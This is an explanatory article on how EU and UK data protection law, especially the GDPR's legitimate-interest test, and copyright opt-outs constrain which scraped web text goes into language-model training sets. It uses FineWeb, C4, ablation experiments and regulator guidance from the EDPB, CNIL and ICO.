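# How the legal basis for scraped training data constrains what models learn

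## How web text becomes training data, and which laws apply

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from text, much of it from the public web. Automated programs copy billions of web pages, developers clean and filter the copies, and the model learns by predicting each next piece of text from what came before it. Much of the copied text is about real people. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, requires anyone who handles such text to have a legal basis. Private developers mostly rely on legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent under three conditions. The last is a balancing test, which requires that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's interest. Regulators read the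 test as a reason to filter some data, honour refusals and leave some websites out. How far this changes what models learn is disputed.

### One page's route into a model

In an invented example, a local newspaper puts a report of a planning meeting online. The report names a councillor and quotes a resident who says that traffic fumes make her asthma worse.

Web pages are collected by a crawler, a program that fetches a page and follows its links to other pages. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but most builders of public datasets start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. The archive exceeds ten petabytes and grows by roughly one crawl a month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. According to a Mozilla Foundation study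 that Common Crawl cites, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

The newspaper can keep its report out at this first stage. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated crawlers which pages they may not visit. *Balancing Discovery and Privacy* (Xue, 2024) shows that two lines in this file block CCBot from a whole site. CCBot may also never reach the report, because it prioritizes addresses near the well-linked core of the web. Common Crawl stores what it fetches in archive files that do not change once written, so a block that the newspaper adds in 2026 stops new visits but does not remove a copy from 2019. Someone at a later stage has to remove that copy through retroactive filtering, the removal of pages collected earlier from websites that have since opted out.

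*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents each step in processing web text after collection for FineWeb, an English dataset from the company Hugging Face. The researchers started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots and extracted the readable text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, but they found too many menus and too much boilerplate in it, and a model trained on their own extraction scored better. They then used a blocklist to remove adult sites, kept only pages that a classifier identified as English, and applied rules to filter out repetitive or garbled text. This left about 36 trillion tokens, the words or parts of words in which developers count training text.

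Then came deduplication. The web is full of mirrors and reprints, and models do worse, and memorise more, when they see the same text again and again. Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words, condenses these into 112 numbers and divides the numbers into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If *s* is the similarity of the two documents on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which comes to 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. One copy, chosen at random, survives. (Reprints also weaken any exclusion by website: if an aggregator has copied the planning report, a block on the newspaper's own site does not remove the text.)

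When the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, 4 trillion tokens remained, and models hardly improved. In one old snapshot, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine tenths that had been removed. The team instead deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens.

Quality filters brought the total down to 15 trillion. Some of these rules are crude. One drops any document in which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, and another drops any document in which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. The newspaper report, written in full sentences, would probably pass, but a council agenda formatted as a list might not. The team dealt with personal data only for the public release, automatically replacing email addresses and public IP addresses but nothing else. The names of the councillor and the resident would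 remain in the data, as would the mention of asthma.

An older dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), was filtered more heavily. Google researchers introduced it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) as about 750 gigabytes of reasonably clean English, taken from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that filtering reduced the English text from 1.1 billion documents to 365 million, and from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. C4's rules include discarding documents with fewer than five sentences and documents that contain any word from a list of obscene terms. The word list alone removed about 30 million documents.

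Developers discard most of what crawlers collect to improve the quality of the training data. The amount of text a legal rule removes is therefore a poor measure of how much the rule harms a model. The harm depends more on whether the quality filters would have kept that text and whether the same information remains available elsewhere.

Developers then mix the filtered web text with other sources. Dodge and colleagues report that the mixture for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages from another web collection, 8% from each of two book collections and 3% Wikipedia. A developer can drop a source or change its weight at this stage. The result is the pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a language model is first trained. The model usually passes over this corpus once or a few times. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model to follow instructions,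 using human judgements of its answers and much smaller sets of examples.

Before pretraining starts, a developer can remove the planning report by deleting a file, but removing it afterwards is much harder. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators, points out in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that current techniques don't make it easy to delete personal data from a trained model. The EDPB adopted these guidelines for public consultation in July 2026, so their wording may still change.

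### What the GDPR covers

*Chapter I* of the regulation, which Luxembourg's data protection authority (the CNPD) publishes online, defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identified indirectly, so "the resident of number 12 who has asthma" is personal data even without a name. Processing means practically anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing and erasing it. Whoever decides the purposes and means of the processing is the controller and carries the main legal responsibility. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU when their processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there.

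In the EDPB's reading, when a developer downloads a dataset that someone else scraped, the developer and the scraper are in principle each responsible for their own processing. If the developer hires a scraper and tells it what to collect, the developer is generally the controller of the scraping as well. Two organisations that decide the criteria together share the responsibility.

A developer who runs a general crawl can hardly avoid collecting personal data. Crawlers visit news sites, forums, social media, public registers and personal blogs, and an untargeted crawl follows whatever links it finds, so its operator has limited knowledge of what it collects. Dodge and colleagues thought it likely that C4 contains personally identifiable information and left counting it to others. Pattern matching can find an email address but not a sentence that identifies somebody by street, job and illness.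 Where personal and other data are mixed, the GDPR applies to the personal part, but the developer would first have to find that part.

The controller therefore needs a legal basis, and the CNPD's *Chapter II* lists the six in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interest. A scraper can't rely on a contract because it has no relationship with the people in its data. A private company training a chatbot is rarely fulfilling a legal obligation, protecting somebody's vital interests, or carrying out a task in the public interest.

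Consent is not a practical legal basis for scraping. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The controller must be able to prove it, and the person may withdraw it at any time. A crawler's operator has no dealings with the resident in the newspaper report, probably has no way to reach her, and may not know that she is in the data. According to the EDPB, the operator cannot infer her consent from the page being public or from the absence of a robots.txt file. Tamás Bereczki and Ádám Liber, lawyers writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, call consent practically impossible for automated, large-scale collection.

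That leaves legitimate interest. But the resident's asthma falls under the special categories of data, which cover health, ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters. Article 9 prohibits processing these unless an exception applies, so a developer needs an exception as well as a legal basis.

### Two laws, two kinds of refusal

Data protection law protects the councillor and the resident described in the planning report, while copyright law protects the journalist who wrote it and the newspaper that published it. A copyright licence from the newspaper therefore does not permit a developer to process the resident's personal data. Data protection law can also apply to text whose copyright has expired or whose author has released it for free reuse, because the text may still contain personal data about living people.

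Both laws provide for refusals, and public debate tends to confuse them. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Article 4 permits copying lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use, for example in machine-readable form. As Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains, the exception also covers commercial mining. A publisher who opts out need not give reasons. A setting in the website's code is enough, and it covers the publisher's content regardless of who appears in it.

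Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, to processing that rests on legitimate interest. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The objection covers one person's data, on however many websites it appears. To act on it, a developer has to find that person's data in the corpus, which is harder than skipping a domain.

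The confusion is understandable because the same file, robots.txt, can matter under both laws. The EDPB's guidelines treat a robots.txt block as a sign that people whose data appear on a site would not expect scraping. Most experiments on "opt-outs" remove websites with such blocks, which imitates one measure that data protection regulators recommend. These experiments do not test what happens when individuals object or when a developer filters out personal data across all sites.

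A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice about the copyright exception, in a dispute between the company Like Company and Google over the Gemini chatbot. In November 2026 the Court of Justice's adviser gave his opinion, which does not bind the judges (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the company's articles. He still addresses them, and concludes that training involves acts of reproduction and that the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions, does not require a different reading of the mining exception. He also thought that Google may be in breach for using articles to answer users' queries, as Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reported.

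In the United States, disputes over training data depend mainly on fair use, a copyright doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. At the end of 2026, whether fair use covers training remains unsettled. In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a firm had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. But in June 2025, two California judges accepted it for AI training in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*.

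### How researchers measure what data does

To find out what a group of pages contributes to a model, researchers run an ablation, in which they train otherwise identical models with and without those pages and compare the results. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues gave every model the same design, 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and, within each experiment, the same number of training tokens. Most filter tests used about 28 billion tokens, and some larger tests used 350 billion. In total, the researchers trained more than 70 models, which took an estimated 80,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Such experiments mostly use small models because they need so much computing.

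The comparison uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Scores need two corrections, one of which is for chance. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, offers four answers to each question, so blind guessing scores about 25%. When Penedo and colleagues kept only the pages that a classifier rated as educational, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens called FineWeb-Edu, the MMLU score rose from 33% to 37%. Measured from the chance level, the score rose from 8 points to 12, an increase of about half. A model that already scores at chance cannot show a loss, however much useful text is removed from its training data.

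The other correction is for noise. Two models trained on different random samples of one dataset, with different random starting values, will not score exactly alike. Penedo and colleagues trained two models for each version of the data, averaged their scores, and chose benchmarks on which repeat runs differed little. Two runs still give only a rough idea of the noise. Their final set of filters raised the average score by about 1%, an effect that noisier benchmarks could easily have hidden.

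Using equal token counts limits what the experiment can show about legal restrictions. If both models train on 28 billion tokens, the experiment measures the effect of a different selection of text but not the effect of having less text. A shortage may not matter to a developer with trillions of tokens to spare, but for a small language or a specialised subject, it could cause most of the harm.

Small experiments can also miss problems that appear at full scale. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs 100 times. In a random sample of one billion tokens, nearly every document looked unique, while in a sample of one trillion, most appeared several times. An ablation on the small sample would not have revealed any harm from the repetition.

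Finally, the choice of benchmark determines which losses are visible. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu beat one trained on FineWeb on exam questions. Penedo and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. By this measure, the FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and programming code, but worse on general web pages and forums such as Reddit.

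## What the legitimate-interest test asks of a training set

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR is one sentence long and doesn't mention crawlers or filters. Regulators have explained how it applies to scraping, most fully in the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only the first version. The final version may take a while, since the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern the EU's law on online platforms, took a year to finalise after the draft. The scraping guidelines apply to private organisations that collect text from other people's websites to train generative AI, but not to companies that train on their own users' data. They set out the regulators' interpretation of the law, and the Court of Justice may disagree with it.

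### Interest, necessity and balance

A developer must first name an interest. The EDPB accepts any interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real at the time, and gives a chatbot that assists users as an example. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, also accepts commercial aims in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), citing a 2024 Court of Justice judgment about the Dutch tennis association.

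A company that builds a general-purpose model often can't say yet what people will use it for. AI companies therefore asked the French regulator, the CNIL, to accept the development of such a model as an interest in itself. Researchers and civil society groups objected that this was too vague, as the CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) reports. The CNIL's compromise, which the EDPB now also recommends, is that the company should at least state whether its objective is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for its own use or for others.

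The requirement to name a legitimate interest excludes almost no text from a corpus. The wording matters later, because a vague interest weighs little in the balancing test. However, in a footnote to Opinion 28/2024, on AI models in general, the EDPB (2024) mentions breaches of intellectual property law among the things regulators should consider when deciding whether an interest is lawful. On that reading, a developer who ignores a web publisher's copyright opt-out could fail the test before any balancing begins.

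Necessity is harder to show. Using personal data must serve the purpose, and there must be no equally effective, less intrusive way to achieve it. The EDPB wrote in 2024 that processing personal data is not necessary if a model that involves no personal data would achieve the purpose. Ablations can help to test this, but the less a model's performance drops when developers filter out personal data, the harder it is for them to argue that they need it.

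Standards differ on how much performance a developer must give up to use less personal data. The EDPB looks for alternatives that work "just as effectively". The CNIL wants developers to choose the technique that uses the least personal data and still gives the intended result, or one of the same order. The EDPB's opinion also quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court of Justice in 2008 on a German central register of resident foreigners. He thought an alternative only had to perform adequately, even if the register was more effective. If a model trained on filtered data scores two points lower on MMLU, it may well be adequate by Maduro's standard, which would make the extra personal data unnecessary. The developer could still argue that the data is necessary because the filtered model doesn't work "just as effectively". The answer also depends on the benchmark, and the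 guidelines don't specify one.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, has become less sure that scraping is necessary. It initially thought that most training of generative AI probably required scraped data. Developers agreed, citing the quantity and variety of text they need. Many respondents from the creative industries disagreed, and the ICO received evidence that some publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. The ICO's *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models* concludes that the question isn't settled, and the ICO expects developers to explain why they can't use another source. The UK has since created a new legal basis called "recognised legitimate interest", but A&O Shearman's *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest* explains that it is separate from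 ordinary legitimate interest. EM Law (2026), a British law firm, describes the three-part test as the ICO's current position.

None of the regulators objects to very large training sets as such. Data minimisation, the GDPR principle that limits personal data to what the purpose requires, allows them, but it requires developers to leave out personal data the model doesn't need and to consider this before the crawl starts. The EDPB adds that using narrower collection criteria, rather than scraping a wide part of the internet, "may be crucial" to showing necessity.

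The balancing test weighs the interests of the people in the data against those of the developer, its users and the public. Wider benefits strengthen the developer's case, and the CNIL gives the example of a speech recognition system that helps people with disabilities fill in administrative forms. Against the developer, the EDPB considers how sensitive the data are, how many people and websites the scraping affects, and what may happen afterwards. It worries that people will censor themselves if anything they post may end up in a model, and that a model with access to web search could identify someone who writes anonymously. The difficulty of deleting data from a trained model also counts against the developer. The ICO calls scraping for AI "invisible processing", and expects developers to struggle with the balancing test if people know too little to exercise their rights.

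Much then depends on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB looks at the kind of website, how public the post was, who the person is and whether the site tried to block scrapers. People who make their own data visible to everyone are generally more likely to expect others to reuse it. In the planning report from the local newspaper, this supports using the words of the councillor, a public figure who speaks in an official role. It gives much less support for using the remark of the resident with asthma, who spoke at a meeting and did not put it online herself.

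The date of collection also matters, because the GDPR's recitals tie people's expectations to the time their data is collected. In the French consultation, many contributors argued that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, nobody could have foreseen that AI systems would be trained on their posts. One contributor replied that people have been able to foresee it since then. If the first group is right, the part of Common Crawl's archive that predates ChatGPT is the hardest to justify. The EDPB takes the middle position that people may now know that others reuse public posts, but can't be said to expect it in every situation and for every kind of data.

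### The demands as operations on data

"Respect reasonable expectations" is too vague to implement in a crawler or a filter. The table below restates the measures in the EDPB's draft as operations an engineer could carry out, and lists the text each one would remove. The last column gives each measure's legal heading in the draft.

| Measure | Paragraph | Text that disappears | Legal heading |
|---|---|---|---|
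| Skip websites that mainly serve minors or hold much sensitive data | 37, 66(b), 74 | Teenagers' forums and social networks; sites about people's finances or whereabouts | Minimisation, balancing, special categories |
| Skip websites that block robots | 37, 64 | Whole sites or sections, with or without personal data | Minimisation, expectations |
| Skip pages behind a login | 66(c) | Posts that only members of a social network can read | Balancing |
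| Skip open pages whose subjects may not know how exposed they are | 66(c) | Directory entries with names, addresses and contact details | Balancing |
| Skip publications that could put people at risk | 66(a) | Reports that identify possible targets of abuse, prejudice or violence | Balancing |
| Skip pages that directly identify people | Example 2, after 34 | News reports, biographies, staff pages, signed posts | Transparency |
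| Filter out categories the model does not need | 37 | Bank transactions, location records | Minimisation |
| Filter by pattern | 38 | Phone and social security numbers; the rest of the page stays | Minimisation |
| Set time limits | 66(d) | Everything from outside the chosen period | Balancing |
| Keep a list of people who object in advance | 66(f) | Data about them on the websites they name | Balancing |
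| Use synthetic data or placeholders | 37, 38, 52, 66(h) | Real names and details; the surrounding sentence can stay | Minimisation, necessity, balancing |
| Prefer reliable sources | 42 | Outdated pages and secondary aggregators, perhaps much informal writing | Accuracy |
| Remove duplicates | 66(i) | Extra copies of the same text | Balancing |

FineWeb and similar datasets already use some of these measures, mostly to improve quality. Pattern filters remove only a few characters per page, while skipping a website removes everything on it, including pages that mention nobody.

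Skipping pages that identify people would remove the most material if developers did it everywhere, because journalism, history and much of Wikipedia are about named people. The EDPB's draft mentions this measure in only one scenario and doesn't make it a general rule. In that scenario, a developer collects twenty years of social media and forum posts that contain no direct identifiers, and cannot contact the thousands or millions of people who may appear in them. The developer publishes the required information on its website and, as a further safeguard, excludes pages where people are directly identifiable.

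The EDPB recommends preferring reliable sources, such as government registries and verified company profiles. This seems to conflict with the rest of its list, which also suggests leaving out sources such as an online register where anyone can look up a person's name, address and contact details. A developer would have to decide whether to include each register individually.

Replacing personal details keeps more of the text than deleting them. In 2024 the EDPB suggested replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, and thought this especially suitable for language models, where the content of the data may not matter. This probably works for the resident in the planning report, because a model can learn how people complain about traffic without the resident's real name. But a fake name for the councillor would train the model on a false statement about who sits on the council, and the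 EDPB also wants developers to minimise incorrect output about people. The CNIL recommends synthetic data only where it doesn't make the model worse, and warns that such data are not automatically anonymous.

A list of advance objections is hard to build. A person would tell the developer which websites carry data about them and give details that identify them there, such as a username. The developer would then have to match those details against each new crawl. This works reasonably well for a forum account but badly for the resident in the newspaper, who may never learn that the report exists, and whom other sites may describe without using her name.

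### Duties and extras

The EDPB distinguishes measures that the GDPR requires of everyone from mitigating measures, which a developer adds when the balancing test would otherwise go against it. Data minimisation already requires a developer to leave out bank records that the model doesn't need, so doing this doesn't count as mitigation. Letting people object before training, without giving reasons, goes beyond what Article 21 requires and can help the developer pass the test.

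Opinion 28/2024 lists other mitigating measures that don't immediately change the text of the corpus. A developer can wait between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. It can also grant erasure requests that it could lawfully refuse, or run media campaigns to tell people about the scraping. If the balance is against the developer and mitigating measures don't correct it, the developer can't rely on legitimate interest.

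French guidance makes the same distinction. The CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026) states that scraping is not prohibited in itself, and separates mandatory measures from additional safeguards. According to *Development of an AI system*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the mandatory measures include precise collection criteria and filters for unneeded data such as bank details. Where filtering isn't feasible, the developer must exclude certain kinds of site, such as those that minors mainly use. The additional safeguards include a default exclusion list with health forums, pornographic websites and genealogy databases.

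The two lists can produce very different training sets. A developer with good filters might keep the anonymous half of a health forum under the mandatory part alone, but would lose the whole forum under the default exclusion list, including advice that identifies no one. The French regulator generally expects some additional safeguards but leaves the choice to a case-by-case assessment, so two developers could both comply with quite different corpora.

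Regulators do not always separate measures that minimise data from measures that limit the effect on people. The EDPB notes that excluding certain sources does both, and websites that refuse scraping appear in both French lists. There is little evidence on how well these measures protect people. The ICO asked for technical safeguards in its consultation and received many suggestions, but apart from theory and proofs of concept, it did not receive enough verifiable evidence to judge whether they work in practice.

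### Why robots.txt counts twice

A robots.txt block first becomes relevant under data minimisation. In its new draft, the EDPB writes that a developer "should" exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, whether through robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that only a human is supposed to solve). This is firmer than Opinion 28/2024, which listed respect for robots.txt among several measures that "may prove useful" where necessity did not already require them. The draft is not entirely consistent, though, because its executive summary says that minimisation measures "could" include this exclusion.

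The block also matters for reasonable expectations. People who know that a website tries to keep robots out are less likely to expect it to be scraped. The EDPB's argument depends on that knowledge, and few users of a website read its robots.txt file. In the CNIL's view, regardless of what people know, processing cannot meet their reasonable expectations if the developer scrapes sites that object through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA.

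The minimisation argument is the weaker of the two. Data minimisation depends on whether a model needs certain personal data, and a robots.txt file contains no information about that. Following these files can remove a recipe site that holds no personal data beyond a few bylines, while keeping a blog about the neighbours because its owner never thought of crawlers. *S’opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (Darous, 2026) lists overloaded servers and copyright alongside data protection as reasons publishers block crawlers. Darous, an engineer at the French regulator, points out that the files grant or refuse permission by page or type of content, and that nobody has yet built a way to object at the level of the individual person.

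The absence of a block on scraping is not consent, so the developer must still meet all three conditions of the legitimate-interest test for personal data on sites that don't block it. Honouring every robots.txt file would satisfy only one of many requirements.

### Worked examples

The EDPB illustrates the test with four short cases, two of which deal only with users' reasonable expectations. In Example 4, someone uploads data to an open platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen, so they can reasonably expect third parties to train AI on the data. In Example 5, users can't reasonably expect this, because the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data.

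Both cases are easy because every signal supports the same conclusion. Many websites fall between them. The local newspaper, for instance, might block AI crawlers in its robots.txt without telling its readers, or it might have neither a block nor a notice. On the French reading, the block alone would settle the question of expectations, while the EDPB's draft leaves it open to argument.

In Example 6, an organisation collects publicly available voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator, but takes no additional measures to protect the training data or to limit unlawful or malicious reuse. It cannot rely on legitimate interest, even though the recordings are public. The missing precautions weigh heavily because a generator can imitate a voice. The CNIL gives a similar case with images, in which the developer scrapes indiscriminately, doesn't exclude pornographic sites, takes no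 steps against memorisation and describes its purpose only as "the provision of new services".

In Example 7, an organisation develops a text generator using only freely accessible sources in which the people concerned have manifestly made the content public, and it excludes copyrighted content. It takes precautions against memorisation and the reproduction of training text, and limits problematic outputs by technical or contractual means. Where it can re-identify people, it helps them to exercise their rights. It names its data sources in a public privacy policy. The EDPB concludes that in such a case the balancing test "may generally be considered as met". The wording is almost identical to that of an earlier example from the CNIL, the French regulator, which took part in drafting the European guidelines.

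The copyright condition in Example 7 is the legal link between the balancing test and experiments on publishers' opt-outs. A developer that honours copyright opt-outs also improves its position under data protection law. The EDPB doesn't explain why respect for publishers should count in a test that protects the people mentioned on their pages. One possible reason is in the footnote on unlawful interests in Opinion 28/2024.

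It is less clear what the condition requires. The EDPB first speaks of excluding "any content protected by copyright", which would leave developers with only the public domain. It then explains in brackets that this means using only public-domain content or content whose rightsholders have not objected to text and data mining. This explanation makes it more likely that developers can also use copyrighted content unless its rightsholders have objected. Researchers have run experiments that resemble both readings, training some models only on openly licensed text and others on corpora that exclude websites blocking AI crawlers.

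Example 7 also requires that the people concerned made the content public themselves. These experiments omit that condition, which could remove more text. A personal blog meets it, but the planning report doesn't as far as the resident is concerned, because the newspaper published her remark. An organisation that followed the example exactly would lose much of the reporting on private individuals and most of what people write about each other on forums. Filtering websites by their robots.txt files keeps such text wherever the site has no block. But Example 7 describes a case that passes the test, and a developer that does less doesn't necessarily fail.

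### Health, religion and other special categories

To use the information about the resident's asthma, the developer also needs an exception to Article 9. One exception covers data that the person has manifestly made public. Hogan Lovells notes that the Court of Justice requires the person to have done this knowingly, through a clear, positive act. The resident mentioned her asthma at a meeting, and it is doubtful that she meant to make it known to everyone online.

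A crawler will collect many such sentences whatever its operator intends. The EDPB looks for a possible solution in *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment about search engines. A search for a person's name can bring up links to pages about that person's health or politics. The Court held that the prohibition applies to search engines, but that it binds an operator only within "the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check the links it shows for a person's name when that person asks.

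According to the EDPB, a developer may be able to use the same reasoning under four conditions. Its processing must resemble that of a search engine in relevant ways. Any special-category data must be incidental and residual, meaning the developer doesn't want the data but some gets through despite its precautions. It must be difficult or impossible to tell whether the corpus contains such data, and how much. The developer must also do what it can to stop the data from spreading.

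That last condition comes with a long list of work:

- Before collection, the developer defines precise criteria, filters out special categories and excludes sites that typically contain such data.
- After collection, it deletes whatever it still finds. It also deletes data when a person's request plausibly indicates that they belong to a special category.
- During development, it protects the model against attempts to extract such data, tests it and adds output filters.
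- After release, whoever uses the model in an AI system monitors the outputs and blocks any special-category data that appear.

For the planning report, this would mean that the developer is not automatically in breach if its filter misses the sentence about asthma, but has to delete the sentence from the dataset once the resident writes to complain. If a model has already learned from the sentence, the EDPB accepts better output filters for now and mentions that machine unlearning, the removal of specific data from a trained model, may later replace them.

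The comparison with search engines is weaker because a language model may absorb the content of a page, and its developer can't simply take it out again, whereas a search engine links to a page that someone else publishes and can remove the link on request. The EDPB warns that the judgment is not a general exemption and is relevant only to similar processing in similar circumstances. If a court found the differences too great, developers would need another exception for the special-category data that slip through, and it is hard to see which one would cover text about third parties.

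In practice, a developer relying on the judgment must show that it can't reliably tell where the sensitive data are, yet must also filter them out. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that the draft is unusually candid about what developers can't know and what models can't unlearn, but that its requirements don't always reflect those limits.

The ICO says a developer's intention doesn't affect whether data belong to a special category, unless somebody could infer the sensitive fact but the developer doesn't mean to. This is compatible with the European draft, under which a lack of intention affects how much the developer has to do about the data. The resident's asthma is health data under both.

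How much text is removed depends on the filter. Article 9 protects data about people, and an encyclopaedia article on asthma contains nobody's health data. A filter that removes only sentences about identifiable patients would keep the article. A cruder filter that looks for medical words, or a rule that excludes health websites, would remove general medical knowledge along with patients' stories. The same applies to text about religion and politics. Cruder filters are easier to build, so imprecise filtering may account for most of what a model loses.

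### If the developer fails the test

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 also covers models whose developers had no valid legal basis for the training data. A regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Any such order must be proportionate. The regulator considers the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data and what is technically and financially feasible, and may also consider that the developer could retrain the model.

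The effect of unlawful training on later use depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does and the company that trained it also deploys it, the unlawful training counts against the company when it relies on legitimate interest again. Another company that wants to deploy the model should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. National law may add restrictions, and the EDPB cites an Italian provision that forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

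If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect that operation. For the model to count as anonymous, the chance of obtaining personal data about anyone in the training set, whether by direct extraction or through ordinary questions, must be insignificant. This gives developers a reason to prevent memorisation, which may let them keep text they would otherwise remove. But relying on anonymity instead of passing the test is risky, because the regulator can still impose corrective measures for the original training.

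## Four views on what the legal test does to models

Developers have to give up some text to pass the balancing test. Regulators think developers can manage without it and that people gain real protection as a result. Privacy and consumer groups think people gain too little. Some academic researchers and some large developers warn, for different reasons, that models will be worse. Teams that have trained models on permitted text respond that capable models are still possible. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the groups are partly answering different questions.

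### Regulators: safeguards make large-scale training lawful

The CNIL's *Artificial intelligence*, which announced the French regulator's first draft guidance on AI, says that data minimisation allows very large training sets. The regulator was responding to people in the field who had told it that minimisation and other GDPR principles would hinder or even prevent AI research. It read the other principles flexibly too. Developers who can't foresee every use of a general-purpose system may describe its type and main functions. They may keep training data for a long time if they can justify it, and they may often reuse public datasets.

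The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) repeats these points after a public consultation and calls the GDPR's requirements "sufficiently balanced" for AI. The regulator expects that if developers follow the rules, people will trust AI more and companies will understand their legal position.

The regulators' best argument is that careful selection can benefit both the model and the people in the data. Developers already discard most of what they crawl, and they lose little by removing bank details or duplicates. To limit memorisation, the CNIL also recommends lowering the ratio of a model's parameters to its training data, which a developer can do by adding text. Deleting rare or outlying data, which the CNIL also suggests, may remove more of value. A rare detail may identify someone, but it may also be the only trace of a dialect word or a village custom.

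Developers can also strengthen their case without shrinking the corpus, because a system's benefits count in the balancing test. The CNIL gives weight to open-source models because they help researchers and teachers. It also gives weight to a private company's system for detecting fraud in online property listings, because users and the public share the company's interest. In another example, a social network trains a chatbot to search and summarise its open forum. The network uses only posts that users have clearly made public, and lets users opt out in advance through a link on the homepage. The CNIL thinks this would generally pass the test.

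The CNIL acknowledges that individuals have little control over how others reuse their public data, and considers it complex, "if not technically impossible", to guarantee people's rights over a trained model. The EDPB adds that even people who expect scraping can hardly put their data out of reach. The CNIL proposes giving people more control before training and correcting the model later. Developers could keep lists of advance objections, record the source of each item so that people can find themselves in the dataset, and retrain periodically so that later requests take effect. The CNIL has also called for a dedicated law on scraping, and offers its current guidance until there is one.

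The regulators are arguing about what the law permits, and they don't claim that a model trained under these safeguards will match one trained without them.

### Privacy and consumer groups: people should decide first

The privacy organisation noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, objects to the choice of legitimate interest as the legal basis. In May 2025 it sent a cease-and-desist letter to Meta, which was about to train on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer advice centre of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, took action in Cologne to stop the plan. The Norwegian Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), wrote to Meta that the company had shown neither that it needed the data nor that its interest outweighed people's rights. The EDPB's draft on scraping would not cover this case, because Meta planned to use its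 own users' posts. But Meta relies on legitimate interest, so it has to pass the same test as a scraper.

Under legitimate interest, a company may use people's data when they stay silent. noyb accepts that this is sometimes right, such as when a bank films a thief who would never agree to it. Schrems sees no comparable reason for AI training. He points out that the Court of Justice refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for targeted advertising, and asks why taking all of a user's data to train AI should be easier to justify.

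An objection may also come too late to have much effect. According to noyb, Meta honours objections only if they arrive before training starts. Meta has released models such as Llama for anyone to download, and it can hardly recall those copies. noyb doubts that Meta could correct or erase somebody's data in a model, or even tell people what the model contains about them. Better filters would not resolve this complaint. A filter might well remove the sentence about the asthmatic resident in the newspaper's planning report, but the developer would still be deciding what to keep without asking her.

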